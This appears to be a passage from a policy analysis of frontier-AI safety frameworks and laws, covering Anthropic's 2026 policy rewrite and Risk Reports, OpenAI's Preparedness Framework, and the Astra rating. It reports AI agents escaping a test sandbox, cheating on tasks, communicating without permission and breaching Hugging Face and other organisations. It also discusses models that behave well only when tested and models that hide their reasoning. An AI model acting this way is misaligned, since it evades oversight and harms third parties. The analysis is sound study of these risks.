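Massachusetts provides some evidence on how firms respond. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act requires large users of toxic chemicals to study their use and plan reductions, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan. Firms do not have to carry out their plans. In a 1997 study that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

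The 80% figure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the law worked. The firms reported on themselves, and one small project was enough for a firm to count. The figure also does not show how much toxic chemical use fell, or how many of the projects would have gone ahead without the law.

The comparison with AI also holds only partly. A factory that uses less of a chemical often saves money, and the Massachusetts regulator encouraged firms to look for reductions that made economic sense. AI developers have a similar financial interest in protecting their weights, which are very valuable to competitors, but much less interest in delaying a release or blocking paying customers. The Massachusetts result therefore suggests that a planning law might improve security, but it is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back a profitable model.

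Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that management-based strategies deserved more attention because they can produce good results, but that the results were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. American factories also had to obey conventional pollution limits while they made their plans, whereas AI developers in California have no equivalent limit on how dangerous a model may be.

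### Weak rules made permanent, or evidence for better ones

Critics of such laws can argue that they entrench weak self-regulation. When SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, the median score was 18%, and a developer could comply with SB 53 without scoring any higher. The law may even lower standards, since the state can now sue developers for breaking specific promises. Legislators may also feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies can oppose stricter proposals by pointing to the law they already obey. Some of METR's readers had a similar worry about voluntary policies in 2023.

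Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the best reply. Ziosi and her co-authors acknowledge that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but they point out that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They accept that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". (Ziosi helped lead the drafting of the EU's safety chapter. One of her co-authors has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

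Both state laws provide for revision. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. From 2028, New York's new office must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. The office can also require more information from developers without new legislation.

But the reply is only as strong as the evidence these laws collect. Developers write the summaries themselves, and neither state requires reports of most near misses. If California receives no incident reports in 2026, the models may have been safe, or there may have been thefts and cyberattacks that did not meet the definition of a reportable incident. Ziosi and her co-authors themselves want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

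The EU's Code is less likely to preserve weak practices, because signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state of the art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond the best practice developers already accept. A developer could not meet that standard just by matching its competitors. Similarly, the tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could not escape liability by showing that other tugs had no radios. A company that copied the best existing provisions could have scored well above even the top framework in SaferAI's ranking.

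## February to August 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy, including the AI research threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also dropped Anthropic's promise to hold a model back if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic had amended the new policy four times by 8 July, when the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

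### The withdrawn promise

In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

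Suppose that Northlake, the invented company from earlier sections, copies Anthropic's policy and trains a model that dramatically speeds up AI research. Northlake's security can keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence agency. Under version 2.2, it would have to pause until its security improved, unless a rival's carelessness meant it could use the exception for competition. Under version 3.4, it could continue once it published a Risk Report explaining why it thought the benefits justified the risks.

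Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection, and it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. But it no longer defines AI Safety Levels for future models, because it found lists of required controls "overly rigid".

Anthropic also narrowed the list of dangers its policy covers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons. It also omits cyberattacks, which Anthropic had previously promised only to keep assessing. Anthropic gave no reason for these changes. Leaving out cyberattacks looks questionable, since OpenAI announced about six months later that one of its models had reached the company's highest threshold in that area.

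### Company plans and industry recommendations

The centre of the new policy is a table with three columns, shortened here:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
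| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument about well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
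| Automated research | Complete security research projects, monitor all critical AI development, test alignment, and get outside review of Risk Reports | Make strong arguments that users backed by leading states, employees with full access, and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe |

The two columns are similar for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most for automated research, where the danger is greatest and Anthropic expects only to "lead the industry" in reducing risk. A company could do that while its models were still very dangerous.

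The recommendations depend on "strong arguments", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are adequate. This is close to the approval system in *Certified Safe*. Until such a system exists, Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

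### The rewritten thresholds

#### New biological weapons

Version 3.0 set this threshold at a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May Anthropic rewrote it. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic defines most of the terms:

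- The scarce experts are world-leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds.
- The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.
- The model substitutes for an expert if the team could use it to design, test, prepare and spread a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists.
- "Otherwise" means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.
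- The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

This threshold is better than the one it replaced. Evaluators can ask whether a model does what a particular kind of specialist does, which is more definite than asking whether it helps "significantly". The threshold also requires a lower level of harm. But the model has to support the whole process, so a company could argue that a model has not reached the threshold if it designs a new pathogen but gives poor advice on spreading it.

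#### Automated AI research

In February Anthropic defined this threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the speed of progress.

Under the July wording, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise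 expect or the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI, whichever is higher.

Anthropic illustrates "double the rate of progress" with an example. If developers use 3 times as much compute in a normal year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two normal years then produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer that doubled the rate would achieve in one year.

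This is much harder than making researchers twice as productive. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while compute grew as before, the yearly gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), equivalent to a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. AI could therefore transform a company's research without meeting this threshold.

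Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it made research much faster but progress did not speed up overall, because the trend might just be continuing. For example, progress might have fallen to half its old rate because good ideas were running out, and AI might restore it. Anthropic noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable". That label determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when Anthropic must respond to its competitors' safety measures. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

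### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances:

- If it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

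Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and would cost it no more to adopt, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation people worry about most. The second promise is especially fragile because it requires evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic had five competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of convincing it, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33% (0.8^5). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

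Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. When Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, the policy therefore favours carrying on, where it previously favoured caution.

### Public goals without an obligation to meet them

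The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals for security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy, most with a target date. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it.

By October 2026 there was enough of a record to judge how this was working. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old wording of each goal, so readers can compare it with the result:

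| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two. Moved one later deadline from 15 May to 30 September, then judged the work broadly achieved |
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, then decided not to set a further goal |
| Check systematically that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Did much of it, but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended. Retired the goal on 19 October |
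| Find jailbreaks in-house at least as well as the outsiders it pays | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |

The jailbreak goal worked well. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months. No outsider has confirmed these results, but the test was specific enough for an outsider to check them.

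The constitution goal shows the weakness of goals that nobody can enforce. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment arguments "thoroughly", did less than it intended, and removed the goal eighteen days after the deadline. It said it was reconsidering which alignment goals were most effective. It also stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. These reasons may be good, but they come from the company that missed part of the goal, and no outsider has the right to ask for better ones.

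Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its target for broad security improvements is July 2027.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all publicly released models, and any model used only inside the company that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and defends its own decision partly by arguing that rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

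The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decides whether each condition applies. The trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their opinion within 30 days. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR has since questioned the method of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was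 low.

A reviewer cannot stop a release, no matter how critical its opinion is. Anthropic has described external review as an experiment, because no established organisation does this kind of work.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second regular Risk Report on 14 August. The 186-page report includes two models that the company uses only internally. One of them, Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the company has no plans to release it. SB 53 requires only a confidential summary of the risks from such a model, so Anthropic voluntarily told the public more than the law requires.

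#### The argument about misalignment

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low.
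3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent it from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
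8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misaligned goals into a model is low.

A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets this out as a calculation in which the total risk is the sum of the risks from known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Each of these risks is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how likely it is to lead to an attempt at serious harm, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument relies on the other two being low. For pervasive misalignment, the first factor is very low and the third is somewhat low, but the post reports finding no estimate for the second.

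Anthropic states these claims in words that could mean very different probabilities. Suppose that a pervasively misaligned model would certainly attempt a catastrophe and that safeguards would fail 40% of the time. The risk is 0.4% (0.01 × 0.4) if "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, and 0.04% if it means 1 in 1,000. The loosest industrial limit in Anderson-Samways and colleagues' range was 0.01% a year.

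#### Where it depends on judgement

Claim 3 shows how much judgement is involved. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately flawed training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and "very unlikely" overall.

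That is a reasonable way to combine evidence if the arguments are independent. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 20% chance of such misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the other three arguments divides those odds by four. If the three are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a chance of about 0.4%. If they all share one flaw, they count as a single argument and the odds fall only to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%. These numbers are invented, but someone still has to judge how independent the real arguments are.

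The arguments probably share a flaw. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass its own alignment assessment, and earlier models could have done the same. Anthropic also warns that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, which would undermine claim 1, the most important of the eight according to the LessWrong post.

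Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, and Anthropic included the review in the report. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the risk assessment, developers consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

#### What changed in six months

Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and warned that it would need to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

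The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to show that a model fell short. Anthropic relied partly on estimates of its own speed. It believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

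The most serious disclosure was that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had not run on about 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic had not yet noticed this in February, when it published its first Risk Report and cited the same classifiers as a success of the old policy.

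Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this and for disclosing mistakes in training. Mowshowitz lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In another, it let AI agents run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

But a Risk Report can only include what the company knows. A reviewer checking the February report's reasoning would probably have missed the gap, while an auditor with access to the systems could have sent test questions through each one. A law that requires reports therefore also needs to give someone the power to inspect the systems.

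### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones take the lead, and the careful ones lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to use than it had expected, because its biology tests left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments to act, particularly when many were more interested in competitiveness than safety.

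Anthropic's last reason is that no company can provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND considers its fifth security level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. This example slightly overstates how hard the old promise was to keep, since Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's next security standard, ASL-4, with RAND's level 4. Level 4 would still have required Anthropic to defend against routine operations by the best state hackers.

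### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea, joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. He thought the company could not realistically protect a model from state-backed thieves within about two years unless it paused development, possibly for years, or slowed it almost as much. He did not think Anthropic should pause or slow down that much alone. He argued that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the company would look alarmist because the evidence was still ambiguous.

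Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. He expected staff to write more honestly about risk if there was no automatic penalty.

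He argues for the Roadmap on the grounds that companies work hardest towards ambitious but achievable goals. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks, which involved many teams and might otherwise have been neglected because no single team was responsible for them. The ASL-4 goal had no such effect because it was so distant that nobody knew where to start.

This is a good argument for having achievable goals but a weaker one for removing the limit. A company can set yearly targets for cutting pollution and still be subject to a law that closes its factory if the water becomes poisonous. Karnofsky would reply that Anthropic could not responsibly promise to obey such a limit alone, and he accepted that companies could not keep the risks low without regulation.

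### Was the old promise ever a constraint?

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the change but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception for competition, or drop the promise and explain why. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred the last option because they considered honesty about constraints better than a commitment that Anthropic would not follow.

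They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain capability.

Critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He wrote that the company promises a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. In the LessWrong version of the essay, he saw some value in the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which the board and the trust can block a decision.

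A promise to stop constrains a company only when the company would rather continue. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic could keep its promise by building filters and improving security, at what it called reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise when it expected keeping it to become very burdensome. Critics can therefore say that the promise never stopped Anthropic from doing anything it badly wanted to do.

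Defenders say the promise was always conditional because it had an exception for careless competitors. But to use that exception, Anthropic would have had to admit the danger and press for regulation, and it removed the promise without having to do either. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last possible moment to make the change would have sent a much worse signal to the industry.

The critics are right that people could not rely on Anthropic's promise to pause, but they are wrong if they mean that the whole policy had no effect. The policy made Anthropic build the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters, sooner and probably better than it otherwise would have.

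The dispute continued through the autumn. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the rewrite among the Anthropic actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with the company's stated concern for safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices.

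In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company can therefore hold back without having promised to, but it can also stop doing so whenever it likes, and Anthropic chose the length of this delay itself.

### What lawmakers can learn from the rewrite

People who want binding rules can cite the rewrite as evidence. The company that wrote the first of these policies, and was probably the most committed to them, concluded that it could not keep its central promise alone. If the obstacle is that rivals would carry on, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them too. Anthropic largely agrees. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving government the authority to block dangerous deployments, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk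 depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

Amodei estimated that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. An American law could therefore stop American developers from overtaking each other, but a pause of several years would still need some agreement with China.

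The rewrite also affects negligence claims. A plaintiff can no longer cite a current promise by Anthropic to pause. But the right-hand column of its table publicly states what the company believes would keep catastrophic risks low, and a plaintiff could use this to show that it knew of stronger precautions. Anthropic would answer that those precautions were unreasonably burdensome for one company. A court would then have to decide whether falling behind a competitor is part of the burden of a precaution, which Hand's formula does not settle.

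People who oppose putting these thresholds into law can cite the same events. Anthropic knew its models better than any regulator did, yet it could not tell whether some of them had passed a threshold it had set itself. It used three definitions of the automated research threshold in less than five months. If a legislature had copied the February wording, courts would now have to decide whether it referred to faster progress or more productive researchers. A legislature could write its own definition, but it would face the same shortage of reliable tests.

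Karnofsky's point about pressure also applies to legislation. A legal threshold that forces a company to stop would give it an even stronger reason to find that its model is below the threshold, so someone other than the developer would have to make that finding. This is less of a problem for reporting duties, because a legislature can require a report every six months, and let inspectors check it, without first defining the point at which AI progress has doubled.

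## June to November 2026: security incidents and newly crossed thresholds

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach. The test asked each agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. While looking for ways to cheat, agents went online and talked to each other without permission. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

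Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alarm to the break-in the next day. By then the agents had taken a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

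Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and going online without permission. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, the company opened a security incident, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. The people leading the incident response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

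METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the May warnings and the final week, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

### Did OpenAI's framework cover a test?

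OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in April 2025, applies to frontier models the company plans to release, and to agents it uses only internally if they are a substantial advance in capability. It also applies to a model still in development if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

A model rated High for cybersecurity needs protections against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". Testing a model may not count as deploying it, however many copies run at once. If it does not, this rule did not require OpenAI to monitor the test. OpenAI's summary of the incident does not mention any threshold.

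In a more relevant passage, OpenAI promised that if it found reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working as expected, it would check the information and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. The team saw such evidence in May. But the passage is about safeguards for deployments, so OpenAI could argue that the promise did not cover a test.

The framework would be more useful to a plaintiff suing for negligence. OpenAI had written that a model able to bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. The plaintiff would not need to prove malicious intent, which Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI did not have.

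OpenAI also had a suitable precaution, monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not use it in these tests. It ran the monitors on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It also left out the protections used in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In a later test, those protections made models more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

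This evidence could help a plaintiff prove factual causation, the point on which the widow in *Grimstad* lost. OpenAI has said publicly that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, and that its newer monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitor with hindsight, and the alert might not have prevented the breach, because the company had not acted effectively on the warnings it did receive.

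OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for the company's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If a test used $1 million of computing, monitoring it would add about $200,000. A jury could easily find that expense reasonable for a test of hacking skills, even though the framework did not clearly require the monitoring.

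### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations. In a letter of 10 August published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), members of Congress noted that this had happened "without Anthropic's knowledge" and asked about possible negligence. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, the members complained that it had not fully answered several questions, including which models and kinds of test the review covered and whether it could now confirm that there were no other breaches. They also asked how close one model had come to obtaining funds.

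Anthropic's framework covered these events even less directly than OpenAI's covered the Hugging Face breach. The February 2026 rewrite left out cyberattacks, so a model's success at hacking did not trigger a threshold. The relevant section, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, commits Anthropic mainly to describing its models' behaviour and monitoring in Risk Reports. Anthropic would discuss an accidental attack on a stranger's computers in its next report, but would not be obliged to stop testing.

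In August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The three breaches make that claim harder to accept. Anthropic could answer that a model in a badly configured test may attack a real company because it believes the company is part of the exercise, which is a different problem from a model knowingly exceeding its instructions. Outsiders would need the logs to tell the two apart, and lawmakers complained in the first congressional letter that Anthropic had not released them.

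### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

In the 2025 framework, this threshold covers a model that can exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or that can invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

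OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, where it scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test. In trials with experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

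These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. If a regulator had needed to prove that Astra met the definition, OpenAI could have argued that it did not. Instead, OpenAI used the holistic judgement its framework allows and chose the stricter rating.

#### What the rating required

The rating triggered OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not publish the framework update it had expected to make first, and it never stopped all work on Astra. It paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

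This was probably not a breach. The halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and OpenAI concluded only on 1 September that its model had. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which counted unresolved doubt as crossing a threshold, the stricter requirements would have applied from 7 August. OpenAI's rule for that period was weaker. It required extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI *forecast* would become Critical.

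OpenAI described its new security measures on 18 August. In a post on 1 September, it added that safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra for serious hacking, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. OpenAI declared in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release.

The framework does not require OpenAI to specify the standard in advance, publish it in any particular form or have anyone else approve it. A court could therefore do little to enforce the promise to halt. A statute that copied this clause would need to require the developer to publish the standard before judging its own model against it.

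#### How good were the safeguards?

The evidence on misuse shows a large improvement. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts, and it places stricter limits on accounts that seem risky.

To test whether Astra would misbehave by itself, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the July test and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it does not prove that Astra's true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 100 tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving.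 OpenAI also designed the test around behaviour it had just been training its models to avoid, so the next failure may look different.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with plans to extend access to more cyber defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. For customers who build on Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, an interrupted task would stop.

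### A threshold met by expectation

Two months later, Anthropic said it had crossed one of its own thresholds. In the 10 November version of the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before a planned public share sale, it stated that it had met its automated research threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newly released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the two documents and concluded that both statements could be true.

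This is because the July policy's threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. The other depends on the pace of progress across several models, and Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling.

Suppose that progress normally adds 10 points a year to some measure of ability, that models up to Mythos 5.2 have raised the pace to 19 points, and that Anthropic expects its next models to raise it to 22. The observed pace has not yet doubled, but Anthropic expects it to, so it can truthfully write that the company has met the threshold even though Mythos 5.2 has not.

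Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed an unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the error in the estimate. An error of up to 10% would put the true factor anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2.

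Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmark results show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old, and safeguards that depend on those results arrive late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not specified which future models it means or how fast it expects them to improve. METR saw more, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some of the forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

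#### What followed from it

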